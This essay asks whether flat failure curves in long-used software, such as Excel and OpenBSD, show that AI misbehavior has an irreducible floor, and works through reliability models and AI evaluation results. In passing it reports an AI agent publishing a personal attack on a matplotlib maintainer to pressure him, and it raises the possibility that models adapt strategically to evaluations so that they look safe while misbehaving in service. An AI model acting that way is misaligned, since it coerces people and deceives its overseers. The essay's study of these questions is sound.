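# Do Residual Failure Rates in Mature Software Predict Irreducible Misbehavior in AI?

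## Software failure rates, AI misbehavior rates and the argument that links them

Software reliability engineering measures how often programs fail and tries to predict how often they will fail later. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) traces the discipline to around 1968, when participants at a NATO conference complained that customers had to buy software "almost as an act of faith in the supplier". Developers have since corrected some programs for decades, and large programs in heavy use still fail occasionally. Some people argue that if decades of patching do not eliminate a program's failures, no amount of training will eliminate an AI model's misbehavior.

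A developer who accepts that conclusion has to decide how much misbehavior to tolerate before releasing a model, while one who rejects it can refuse to release a model until there is none. Much of the disagreement depends on a few technical terms for different things that people usually call "bugs".

### One fault in one spreadsheet

In September 2007 Microsoft confirmed that Excel 2007, the newest version of a spreadsheet program then more than twenty years old, displayed some products wrongly. The formula =850*77.1 should give 65,535, but Excel showed 100,000. According to Microsoft's *Fix for issue in Excel 2007 involving calculation of numbers around 65,535* (2007), this happened in 12 very specific cases, and the number in memory was correct each time. Doubling the cell therefore gave the right answer, 131,070, so the sheet appeared to show that twice 100,000 is 131,070, as BetaNews'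 *Microsoft Acknowledges Floating Point Bug in Excel 2007* (2007) pointed out.

A *fault* (also "defect" or "bug") is a mistake in a program that can cause a failure when certain inputs reach it. Excel's fault was apparently in the routine that turns a stored binary number into digits on the screen. A *failure* is an occasion on which a system's external behavior is wrong, such as each time Excel wrongly displayed 100,000. The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, which separates "dormant" faults from "active" ones. Excel's fault stayed dormant on any machine that never computed one of the 12 values. The paper also counts it as a failure when a program meets its specification but the specification described the job badly. This has some bearing on AI, where the written rules leave many situations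 out.

The *failure rate* is the number of failures per hour of use or per request, and it is meaningful only for a stated *usage pattern*, the mix of inputs that a system meets in service. (Reliability engineers use the term "operational profile".) By Microsoft's count, Excel could store about 9.2 × 10^18 different numbers, so someone who picked stored numbers at random would hit one of the 12 that triggered the fault about once in 770 quadrillion tries. But nobody uses a spreadsheet that way, and 65,535, the largest number that sixteen binary digits can hold, turns up in technical work more often than its neighbors. Joel on Software's *Explaining the Excel Bug* (2007) described the chance of meeting the fault in real calculations as "microscopic", which is surely right for most people. The failure rate was zero for nearly everyone, but it would have been 100% for an invoice for 850 items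 at 77.10 each. The fault would have appeared every time someone opened that sheet, because ordinary software gives the same result whenever it gets the same inputs, as the National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) notes.

The *discovery rate* is the number of faults that people find per month. It depends on how hard they look as well as on how many faults exist. Beta testers missed Excel's fault, which was discovered in public use. A month without discoveries may mean that the program has no faults or that nobody was testing it, and a rising count may only reflect a larger test team. Bug databases record discoveries, so they are a poor substitute for a record of failures.

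The fault came from new code in an old program. Plus' *Excel 2007 Bug* (2007) quotes a Microsoft employee who said that the faulty code was introduced in an overhaul of Excel's calculation routines for the 2007 version. Microsoft released a correction on October 9, 2007, which removed the failure for all 12 values on every updated copy.

### How a language model misbehaves, and how testers count it

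A language model is also a program, but nobody writes its behavior line by line. Developers first expose it to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, like the field at large, calls pre-training. In post-training, they refine it with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. The result is a very large set of numerical weights, so there is no single line of code to check for a fault. Developers usually correct unwanted behavior with more training, which can have side effects. *Alignment as a verification problem*, a series on the CTO blog of Foretellix, which makes testing tools for self-driving vehicles, describes failures that arise because later training weakened something the model had learned earlier.

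To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that answers can still vary at "temperature 0", a setting that always takes the most probable token, because servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and a different batch size changes the rounding in the arithmetic.

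The failure rate per request is the sum of u(x) × p(x) over all inputs, where u(x) is the share of all use that consists of input x and p(x) is the chance of a failure on that input. For Excel every p(x) is 0 or 1, while for a language model it can be anything in between. If a prompt leads to a violation once in 200 tries, a single test run will miss the problem 99.5% of the time, but users who send that prompt 10,000 times a day will still get about 50 violations a day.

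*Misbehavior* here means an AI model acting against its developer's stated rules or its user's legitimate instructions. Anthropic (2026) cites a much-publicized case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Submitting code with an arithmetic slip would have been a technical error instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction based on what the system knows. It defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake as the system causing harm without knowing that it will. It uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias that the model learned as a kind of instinct and cases where training left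 the model believing that a harmful act is good. A definition based on rules and instructions avoids having to settle what a model knows, but it counts some innocent slips as misbehavior.

Shah and colleagues use a separate class, misuse, for cases where a hostile user disguises a forbidden request and the model complies, because the bad intent is the user's. How often this happens depends on how hard attackers try, so ordinary usage patterns don't determine the rate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates security from reliability because assessing security requires an account of the attacker, while engineers can study reliability in benign use. It also separates reliability from safety. A system that fails often but harmlessly is unreliable but safe, while one that fails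 once a decade with catastrophic results may be reliable but unsafe.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) of OpenAI describe 596 short test conversations that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec, the company's published rulebook. The model under test answers each one. A second model reads the rulebook, the conversation and a short note on what compliance would mean, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. An answer counts as compliant if the median of five such scores is 6 or 7. GPT-4o, an older model, complied in 72% of cases. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by frequency in real use. The rulebook also covers the quality of the model's work, so some of the remaining 28% is probably poor work rather than misbehavior.

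A model's failure rate can more than double depending on what is counted. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models encourage unhealthy emotional attachment, using 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks on the replies. xAI's Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks but committed at least one violation in response to 32.2% of the messages. Neither figure is a rate for everyday conversation, because the study kept only checks that at least one of three older models had failed.

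Different tests of the same rulebook can give very different figures. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) turns published rulebooks into test prompts, four for each rule, the last of them under adversarial pressure. It reports that GPT-4o fails 70.7% of the hard constraints that bind it in OpenAI's Model Spec. This figure is not directly comparable with Guo and Wolfe's 28%, which is a share of prompts rather than of a selected class of rules and comes from different prompts and a different grader. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, doubts that even "95% adherence" would necessarily mean much. Chan adds that tests can miss patterns of real use such as extremely long sessions, which may weaken a model's safeguards.

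### What a flat curve can be

If a decent series of failure rates drops steeply at first and then seems to level off, at least five different situations could have produced that pattern.

The curve may have reached a *floor*, a level above zero that the rate approaches but does not go below, however much more of the same work people do. This can happen when a test team works from a fixed list of cases. The team corrects only the failures that the list covers, so the rate settles at the level produced by the remaining failures. A rate that holds steady for a long time, while the work continues and the usage pattern stays the same, is good evidence of a floor if there is also a known mechanism of this kind, but much weaker evidence than it seems if there is not.

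The reason is *slow decline*, in which a rate keeps falling toward zero, but so slowly that it looks flat. For example, a program might fail 10/t times a month when it is t months old. (The logarithmic Poisson model, one of the classical models that the National Research Council lists, takes this form at late times.) Its rate falls from 10 failures a month at month 1 to 0.20 at month 50, 0.17 at month 60, 0.10 at month 100 and 0.05 at month 200. The drop between months 50 and 60 is so small compared with the earlier one that an observer at month 60 might well conclude that the program will not improve further, even though its rate is still falling toward zero.

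Worse, a curve with a real floor can pass through the same points. The right-hand column below follows the formula 0.10 + 0.10 × (2/3)^((t − 50)/10), which never goes below 0.10.

| Month | Slow decline, 10/t | Curve with a floor at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 60 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 70 | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| 120 | 0.083 | 0.106 |
| 240 | 0.042 | 0.100 |

These two programs would be indistinguishable in any realistic record from month 40 to month 70. Real data are also noisy. A single installation of the first program would fail about twice between months 50 and 60, and an analyst would need to watch about 1,300 installations for a month at each date to tell a rate of 0.20 from one of 0.17 with ordinary statistical confidence. A longer record would separate the curves, because the failure rate multiplied by the program's age stays at 10 under the 1/t law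 but grows without limit if the rate has a floor.

On the 1/t curve, the failure rate falls toward zero but the failures never stop, and people who argue from old software tend to overlook this. The program will fail about 23 more times between months 60 and 600, and about 23 times again over the following 5,400 months. It will still be failing at any age, even though its failure rate has no floor above zero.

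New faults may also be replacing old ones. The *turnover level* is the failure rate at which new faults enter as fast as developers remove old ones. The National Research Council observes that corrections sometimes introduce further defects, and Excel's fault arrived with a deliberate improvement. If four new faults enter each month and developers remove a tenth of those present, the total settles at 40 and stays there as long as both rates hold. Turnover can be tested by tracking the failure rate after developers stop changing the program except to repair it. With no new faults arriving, the 40 faults would fall to about 11 within a year. If the failure rate falls in the same way, turnover caused the flat stretch, and if it stays level, something else did. The age of the faults is also evidence, since turnover implies that many of them are in recent code.

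A flat curve may, however, reflect the limits of the test rather than the system. The *measurement limit* is the lowest rate that a test can distinguish from zero or from errors in its own scoring. With 596 prompts and one answer to each, the smallest nonzero violation rate that can appear is 0.17%. If the grader wrongly marks 2% of good answers as violations, a perfect model will show a violation rate of 2% in every release. The remedy is to use more prompts, replace the grader, and have people recheck the answers it marked as violations. When Rhodes and Singer re-scored stored answers with two additional grader models, a single model's absolute score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the ranking of the models stayed the same. Huang and colleagues also found the ranking nearly unchanged under other graders. These results are reassuring for comparing models but less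 so for establishing a floor, which depends on the absolute score.

Finally, there may be a *proven lower bound*, a mathematical result that a given kind of system must err at or above a certain rate under stated conditions. For example, any system that has to predict fair coin tosses will be wrong half the time on average, though it need never be wrong if it is allowed to decline to predict. A failure-rate curve cannot establish such a bound, however flat it is. The evidence has to be a proof and a check that the real system meets the proof's conditions, and disputes are usually about whether it does.

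A flat curve is even harder to interpret when it shows the discovery rate instead of the failure rate. Foretellix, drawing on experience with chips and vehicles, gives two ordinary explanations for a leveling discovery rate. The remaining risk may be acceptable, or the testing may be stuck, with testers repeatedly missing faults that are there. For highly capable AI, the series adds the possibility that the system is adapting strategically to the evaluation. Measured violations could then level off near zero while the rate in service stays high, which is the opposite of the grader's 2%. Foretellix suggests testing earlier snapshots of the system with tests never used on them before, on the theory that deceptive behavior has to develop gradually and is easier to detect before it is fully formed.

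### Three senses of "irreducible"

People who call a failure rate irreducible may mean that the present method cannot lower it further. A floor is irreducible in this sense by definition, but another method might still lower the rate. If the test team with the fixed list started drawing its cases from real use, its failure rate would fall below the floor. A turnover level is irreducible in the same limited sense, since it lasts only while developers keep changing the program at the same pace.

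Or they may mean that nobody can lower the rate at an affordable cost. The program with the 1/t curve will get down to 0.01 failures a month, but only after 1,000 months, or 83 years. For a company that has to decide this quarter, the difference between such a slow decline and a floor may not matter. It would matter if the work became cheaper, for example because automated testing did in a week what used to take a year.

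In the strongest sense, "irreducible" means that no system of the given kind could do better in principle, whatever the method or budget. Only a proven lower bound on the failure rate supports that claim. A measurement limit supports none of the three senses, because it is not evidence of how often the system fails.

Claims about AI easily shift between what is impossible in principle and what particular methods can't achieve on particular budgets. "Models will always misbehave at some rate" sounds like a claim of the first kind, but the evidence from old software, even read generously, supports only the second.

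### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the inference from old programs to AI models comes apart into four claims:

1. Mature software keeps failing despite patching.
2. The level it reaches is a floor.
3. AI models have the features that produce that floor.
4. What holds for the rate of software failures therefore holds for AI misbehavior.

The argument starts from a resemblance between the curves for software failure and AI misbehavior, but its strongest form appeals to a shared cause. Large programs and large models both accept far more possible inputs than anyone can check, and developers learn of many problems only after the system has gone wrong. If those conditions keep old software failing, it would be odd for AI to be exempt. Refuting a premise would not show that AI misbehavior can reach zero, because models may keep misbehaving from causes specific to them.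 Random sampling is an obvious candidate.

The first premise is the most modest. Programs that had run for years in heavy use without a failure would count against it, if someone was recording failures and people were not using only a few safe routines. A few such programs would not refute a claim about software in general, but they would show that persistent failure is not inevitable, and it would then be important to know what their developers did differently. A long list of newly found faults would not confirm the premise unless we also knew roughly how often those faults cause failures.

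The second premise is much stronger than the first and does not follow from it, as the 1/t program shows. The second premise fails if the failure rates of old programs keep falling when observers follow them for long enough, or if they drop once developers stop adding features. A new method that removed a whole class of failures would be subtler counterevidence. The old method would still have a floor, but that floor could no longer be called irreducible in principle.

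Refuting the third premise requires knowing what produces the floor in software and showing that AI models lack it. If the cause is turnover, a model whose weights stay fixed after release does not share it, at least until the developer replaces the model. If the cause is the impossibility of testing every input, models do share it. Their failures may even be harder to fix, because Microsoft could repair the display of 12 numbers and know that those 12 would stay correct, whereas further training shifts probabilities across many inputs at once. Models could therefore lack the causes of software's residual failures, which would make the premise false, and still misbehave for other reasons.

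The fourth premise would be open to doubt even if the other three were secure. Software failures are mostly what Shah and colleagues call mistakes, since nothing in the program works against the people who test it. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce harm from AI mistakes drastically because there is no adversary, and they treat misalignment separately because there the AI is the adversary. Mistakes might therefore persist at some minimum rate even if misbehavior disappeared, or become rare while misbehavior stayed common. The premise would be weakened if the two rates diverged when measured across the same models. Huang and colleagues found a hint of this. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra do better than Grok-4.7 on general benchmarks but break more of the rules on emotional attachment, and letting models reason for longer before they answer does not lower their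 violation rates. The refutation would be stronger if a kind of misbehavior vanished, under a test sensitive enough to detect it, from models that still made ordinary technical errors. The premise would gain support if the two rates rose and fell together across many models, and especially if the same change in training moved both.

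## Why each further gain in software reliability costs more

Testing tends to remove a program's most frequent failures first. The remaining faults are rarer, so each takes longer to find, and correcting it prevents fewer failures. In large programs, after t tests with every discovered fault corrected, the chance that the next test fails is often about k/t, where k is a constant for the program. A tenfold gain in reliability therefore takes about ten times the testing. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) tries to explain this relationship, which seems to contradict how single faults behave.

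### How exponential decay adds up to k/t

Suppose a fault makes a randomly chosen test fail with probability E. It goes undetected in one test with probability 1 − E and in t tests with probability (1 − E)^t, which is very nearly exp(−Et) when E is small. A fault with E = 1/1,000 has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tests, but only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000.

This fault makes the next test fail only if it is still in the program and the test triggers it. The probability of both is E × exp(−Et). If two faults rarely make the same test fail, the program's failure rate is the sum of these terms over all its faults.

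Early models, such as the Jelinski-Moranda model of 1972, assumed that all faults were equally easy to trigger. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002) describes this model and several related ones. If all faults are equally easy to trigger, the total failure rate falls exponentially with testing. A program with 70 faults, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure in any test (E = 1/1,000), would start at 70,000 failures per million tests and fall to about 3 per million after 10,000 tests.

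In the next example, the 70 faults have very different rates. Ten have E = 1/100, ten have E = 1/1,000, and so on down to ten with E = 1/100,000,000. The table shows how many failures each group would cause per million further tests.

| Chance that one test triggers the fault | After 1,000 tests | After 10,000 tests | After 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,679 | 0.5 | 0 |
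| 1 in 10,000 | 905 | 368 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 90 | 37 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Rarer (20 faults) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 70 faults (rounded) | 4,698 | 470 | 47 |

When each tenfold range of failure rates starts with the same number of faults, a tenfold increase in testing cuts the software's failure rate by only a factor of ten. After testing for time t, nearly all faults with rates well above 1/t have been removed, while nearly all those with rates well below 1/t remain but rarely cause failures. Most failures therefore come from faults with rates near 1/t. The number of these faults stays about the same as t grows, but each contributes an amount proportional to 1/t, so the total failure rate also falls as 1/t. If the initial density of faults at rate E is k/E, the failure rate after testing is the integral of E × (k/E) × exp(−Et) over all E, which equals k/t.

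Each tenfold increase in testing also finds only ten more faults. After 100,000 tests, about 33 of the 70 faults remain, although the failure rate has fallen to less than 1/2,000 of its starting value. Well beyond 100 million tests, even the rarest group of faults will be running out, and the failure rate will decline exponentially. The k/t law holds over a wide middle range, and the failure rate has no lower limit above zero.

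Brady and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on this arrangement of rates. If the failure rate never rises during testing, the number of faults found in t tests must be at least t times the present rate. That number cannot exceed N, the number of faults at the start, so the present rate cannot exceed N/t. This is only an upper bound, and a program could have a much lower failure rate, as the one with 70 equal faults does. Brady and colleagues infer from the difficulty of debugging large programs that their rates are not much lower than the bound. The k/t law is therefore partly an observation about the spread of fault rates in real programs.

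*Software reliability* provides decent evidence that the failure rates of individual errors vary widely, from an experiment in which researchers repeatedly debugged software with independently generated inputs. The logarithm of the program's failure rate fell almost linearly with the number of errors corrected, which also implies that the failure rate declines roughly as 1/t.

Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) suggest a cause in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*. Code deep inside a program runs only if a series of decisions goes a particular way, so the chance that it runs is a product of many probabilities. Ten decisions at 50% each give a chance of about 1 in 1,000, while ten at 20% give about 1 in 10 million. Products of many varying factors tend toward a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Bishop and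 Bloomfield found roughly this pattern in how often the parts of a 10,000-line European Space Agency program ran. With a log-normal distribution, the failure rate falls somewhat more slowly than 1/t at first and faster later.

### Adams's data from IBM

This line of research began with Ed Adams's *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), which analyzed failure reports for nine widely used IBM products. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his figures, which are averaged here over the nine products. The left column shows how long, on average, one user would have to run the software to encounter a given fault once.

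| Use per failure, in years | Share of corrected faults | Share of failures for a typical user |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults that IBM corrected would each have caused a given user a failure once in 5,000 years. Faults that rare are found only because many people run the same software. With 5,000 machines in constant use, one such fault causes about one failure a year. When faults are grouped by how often they cause failures, the two rarest groups required 61.6% of the corrections but accounted for only 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent groups required 1.4% of the corrections and accounted for 53.7% of the failures. The share of faults in the rarest group varied little across the nine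 products, from 31.2% to 34.3%.

These figures fit the k/t law imperfectly. Failure rates differ by a factor of about 3.2 between neighboring groups, so under the law every group should contain roughly the same number of faults. The number instead grows 2.5-fold from the most frequent group to the next, and this growth shrinks to 1.2-fold at the rare end. Brady and colleagues acknowledge the change and count the data as good agreement, which seems fair for the rarer faults but generous for the frequent ones. Where the numbers are still growing, a tenfold gain in reliability takes more than ten times the testing. Bishop and Bloomfield cite an analysis by Mullen in which a log-normal distribution fitted Adams's data better than Adams's own power law.

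The evidence is also old, gathered on mainframes between 1975 and 1980. Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny but notes that it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM knew this because it charged by machine use.

Suppose a program fails once in 100 hours after 1,000 hours of testing and correction. Under the law, reaching one failure in 1,000 hours takes 10,000 hours of testing in total, and reaching one in 10,000 hours takes 100,000, which is more than eleven years on a single machine. The second improvement takes ten times as much additional testing as the first and prevents a tenth as many failures, so preventing each failure takes a hundred times as much testing.

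Users can supply the hours of operation, provided they report failures and the developer corrects the faults. A thousand installations running continuously accumulate 100,000 hours in just over four days. A popular program therefore improves much faster than an obscure one, but if its user base stays the same size, the next tenfold gain in reliability still takes nine times as long as all the operation before it.

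### A ceiling that depends only on the number of faults

In 1996 Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield published a bound on a program's failure rate that doesn't require knowing how failure rates vary between faults. Their 2002 paper, *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, restates and extends the bound.

After t hours of use, a fault's expected contribution to the failure rate is again E × exp(−Et), where E is now the fault's failures per hour. The contribution is small when E is large, because the fault has almost certainly been removed, or when E is tiny, because the fault rarely causes a failure. Setting the derivative with respect to E to zero gives exp(−Et) × (1 − Et) = 0, so the maximum is at E = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(e t) and e is about 2.718. N faults can therefore contribute at most N/(e t) to the expected failure rate.

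For 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the bound is 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or 0.0037 failures an hour, which is about one failure every 270 hours. In the worst case, all 100 faults began with a rate of one failure per 10,000 hours, and about 37 of them would remain after that much use. The same program would need about 368,000 hours of use to guarantee an expected rate of one failure in 10,000 hours.

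Real programs usually fail less often than the worst-case bound allows, because their faults don't all have the worst possible failure rate. If the rates follow a log-normal distribution with the spread typical of complex software, Bishop and Bloomfield's later bound is two or three times lower, but it also falls as 1/t. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, checked the worst-case bound on a nuclear reactor shutdown program with 12 known faults. The failure rate calculated from those faults stayed below the bound under each of three patterns of test input.

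The weak point is N, which developers have to estimate before they have found the faults. Pai notes that the prediction is invalid if more faults turn up than estimated. Developers may also need to see several failures before they can correct a fault. If they need d failures per fault, the bound becomes N × d/(e t). With d = 5, the bound in the example rises fivefold to 0.018 failures an hour, but it still approaches zero as use accumulates.

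### New code and faulty fixes

Now suppose developers keep adding code, which brings in r faults a month. They correct every fault they discover, and each correction introduces a new fault with probability b. When the number of faults in the program is steady, developers discover faults at the same rate as new ones are introduced, so the number discovered per month, D, satisfies D = r + bD, which gives D = r/(1 − b). With r = 2 and b = 0.2, developers discover an average of 2.5 faults a month indefinitely, two from new code and 0.5 from earlier corrections.

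The number of faults in a program depends partly on how much effort people put into finding them. Suppose developers add 2.5 faults a month. If people find a tenth of the faults present each month, the total settles at 25. If they double their effort and find a fifth, discoveries rise temporarily before returning to 2.5 a month, but the total falls to 12.5. A level discovery rate is therefore evidence of how fast developers are adding faults, but rather poor evidence of how often users encounter failures. If users find every fault, and each causes one failure before it is corrected, users have 2.5 failures a month in total. If testers catch half the faults before release, users have about 1.25.

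When r = 0, each original fault leads on average to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + ... = 1.25 corrections, so a program with 100 faults needs about 125 corrections to remove them all. If developers find a tenth of the faults each month, the total shrinks by 8% a month instead of 10%. After a year, 25 faults become about nine, compared with seven if every correction were perfect. As long as b is below 1, faulty fixes alone slow the decline but don't stop it. At b = 1, each correction would replace one fault with another, so the number of faults would never fall.

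Measured values of b are well below 1. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a software blog post, quotes Capers Jones's estimate that roughly 7% of fixes contain a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, examined fixes made after release to Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which involve the timing of operations that run at once, 39% were incorrect. Developers who had never touched the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

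Some incorrect fixes merely fail to remove the original fault, so these percentages probably overstate b. Even taken at face value, they imply an average of 1.32 corrections per original fault at 24.4% and 1.64 at 39%. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues study cases where repairing one bug introduces a second, whose repair may introduce a third. With b = 0.2, fewer than 1% of original faults would lead to three faulty repairs in a row.

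One claim that doesn't fit is Cobb and Mills's report that Adams found most failures originated in attempts to correct earlier ones. In the turnover model, b is the share of discovered faults that come from corrections, so if "most failures" also means most faults, b would have to exceed 0.5. But Brady and colleagues credit Adams with a model in which each failure removes a net 0.85 of a fault, which implies a b of about 0.15. The lower figure is closer to later measurements. Even if b were 0.6, each original fault would lead to 2.5 corrections on average, and there would be no floor.

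A steady supply of new code can keep the failure rate from approaching zero. Brady and colleagues similarly derive a failure rate of k/t plus a constant for a biological species, in which mutation keeps adding defects while selection removes them. New code has the same effect in software, and even a small amount can cause most of the failures. If the old part of a program fails once in 100,000 hours after a million hours of use, a new module that fails once in 1,000 hours will cause about 99% of the failures.

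The theory gives good reason to expect that old programs will keep failing for a very long time, but the only floor it predicts for the failure rate is the level at which new code adds faults as fast as old ones are fixed. This complicates the argument from old software to AI. Long-lived programs such as Firefox, curl and OpenBSD keep receiving new code, so this turnover is an obvious possible explanation for any flat stretch in their failure records.

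### Why a change in use exposes old faults

The k/t law and the N/(e t) bound both assume that test or user inputs come at random from a usage pattern that doesn't change. But testers usually concentrate on the features they know, and their measured failure rate drops quickly because they exhaust the faults in a small part of the program. Brady and colleagues, drawing partly on their own experience of software development, report that important bugs often turn up quite quickly when the program passes to another tester.

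A change in how people use the software has the same effect. Rarely used code also gets little testing, so its faults survive and do no harm until people begin to use that code more. Bishop found that when the reactor program's test inputs clustered around the middle of their range, the bound on its failure rate rose 115-fold if the inputs in service were spread evenly and 346-fold if they clustered at the extremes. Much of the program's checking code deals with extreme values, and the central test inputs had hardly exercised it. When the test inputs were spread evenly, the bound rose by at most 21% if the inputs in service clustered at the middle or the extremes.

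Smaller shifts in a program's inputs can also change its failure rate. In *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), Derek Jones reran missile-detection programs that AI coding agents had written to a common specification. Without adding any faults, he changed how the simulated radar points were distributed, which raised the failure rate of three programs by up to 3.9 times, although one Python version failed less often.

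If use then stays the same and developers correct the faults they find, the failure rate resumes its decline, and Bishop expects the bound to return eventually to N/(e t). If use keeps changing, the rate rises and falls in a saw-tooth pattern, and its average can look like a floor for years. This pattern resembles the effect of turnover, but changing use exposes faults in old code.

The law and the bound both assume that faults are independent. If several faults make the same test fail, adding their separate rates overstates the total, so the bound remains conservative. But one fault can also hide another. A program that crashes at the first step never reaches a mistake in the second. Correctly fixing the crash then raises the second fault's failure rate, which breaks the assumption.

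### Finding faults without waiting for failures

Under random testing, a fault that makes one test in a million fail takes about a million tests to find. The effort of finding it by reading the code depends on how complicated the code is and hardly at all on how often it runs. Testing with random numbers would almost never have exposed the display fault in Excel 2007, but someone checking the conversion routine could in principle have found it by considering each path through the code once.

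Cobb and Mills advocate a method built on this idea. Before anyone runs the code, developers construct an argument that each piece meets its specification. A separate team then tests the result on inputs drawn from expected use. Cobb and Mills report that such arguments leave two to five corrections per thousand lines for later stages, compared with 10 to 30 when programmers debug their own units. Software for an IBM typewriter, developed with some of these techniques, had been used by millions of people for more than six years without a reported failure. Cobb and Mills were promoting the method and selected the projects they list, and a typewriter is much simpler than an operating system. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every program's failure rate must decline slowly along the same k/t curve.

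Cobb and Mills calculate from Adams's data that each correction prompted by usage-based tests raises the average time between failures 21 times as much as one prompted by tests that find rare and frequent faults equally well. Reasoning about code also finds faults regardless of their frequency, so it has the same disadvantage while frequent faults remain. It becomes more attractive once those are gone, or when a single rare failure would be a disaster.

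Some mistakes are much harder than others to notice when reading code, so a team that relies on reading alone may also see diminishing returns, as the remaining faults are increasingly those that are hard to spot rather than those that are hard to trigger in testing. Combining the two methods helps because a fault that almost never causes a failure may be obvious in the code. A complete proof avoids both problems by covering every input at once, but only for the properties that someone has written down.

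## What long records of mature software show

Many projects have published years of records about their faults, but hardly any recorded how much people used the software. The records therefore give discovery rates, and readers have to infer failure rates. Most of the good records also cover only *vulnerabilities*, the faults that an attacker can exploit, because developers tend to date and document those more carefully than ordinary bugs. These records can still show whether old programs run out of faults, and whether a plateau in the count means that few are left.

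### Whether repairs use up the supply of flaws

Publishing a vulnerability lets attackers use it on every machine whose owner has not installed the repair. Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that this risk is justified only if someone hostile would probably have found the same flaw anyway. That is likely if a program has few flaws and unlikely if it has an enormous number. If there are few, each repair also noticeably reduces the number left, so the discovery rate should fall as the program ages.

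Rescorla used ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to test whether the rate at which flaws are found falls as software ages. He focused on Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He fitted straight lines and exponential curves to the number of flaws found in each quarter after release, and found no statistically significant trend in any of the four. He then grouped flaws from many programs by the year they first appeared, and the discovery rate clearly declined only for the 1999 group. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant discovery rate.

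This is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. The best-fitting curves for FreeBSD and Red Hat fell by half in about two years, but they were based on only 39 and 51 vulnerabilities, and their standard errors were nearly as large as the estimates. Windows NT 4.0 is better evidence for Rescorla's view, with 111 vulnerabilities over more than six years and a fitted line that sloped slightly upward. Rescorla also argued that errors in the index mostly made flaws look younger than they were, which would exaggerate depletion.

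Two years later, Ozment and Schechter tried to settle the question in *Milk or Wine* with more accurate dates for each flaw. They chose the operating system OpenBSD because its developers have long put security first, reasoning that if repairs did not improve security there, they presumably would not in less careful projects. They followed fifteen releases over 7.5 years, starting with version 2.3, released in May 1998. They merged the project's security page with four public databases, then read earlier versions of the source code to find out when each flaw had entered.

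Of the 140 vulnerabilities in the study, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3. At least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since version 2.3, so most of the flaws were old mainly because most of the code was old. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, and the 95% confidence intervals (43 to 73 and 18 to 38) do not overlap.

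The table below uses their release-by-release counts to compare the first seven releases with the last seven, a comparison they do not dwell on. It leaves out the middle release, and each column covers about three and a half years.

| Vulnerabilities repaired | First seven releases | Last seven releases |
|---|---|---|
| Already in version 2.3 | 55 | 29 |
| Added later | 18 | 31 |
| All | 73 | 60 |

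OpenBSD's supply of old flaws was running down, but flaws in newer code offset half of that decline. The bottom row alone shows a drop of 18%, which is small enough to be chance, so a reader who saw only that row might well conclude that OpenBSD had reached its floor. Only the dates of the flaws reveal the turnover pattern.

The decline was slow, though. Half of the old flaws reported during the study took more than 2.6 years to surface. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models, and only the logarithmic model, in which the discovery rate approaches a 1/t curve at late times, fitted acceptably. Under that model, the rate fell from one old flaw every 20 days at the start of the study to one every 42 days at the end. They also used the model to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, but that share is hard to interpret because the model has no fixed total of flaws to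 find.

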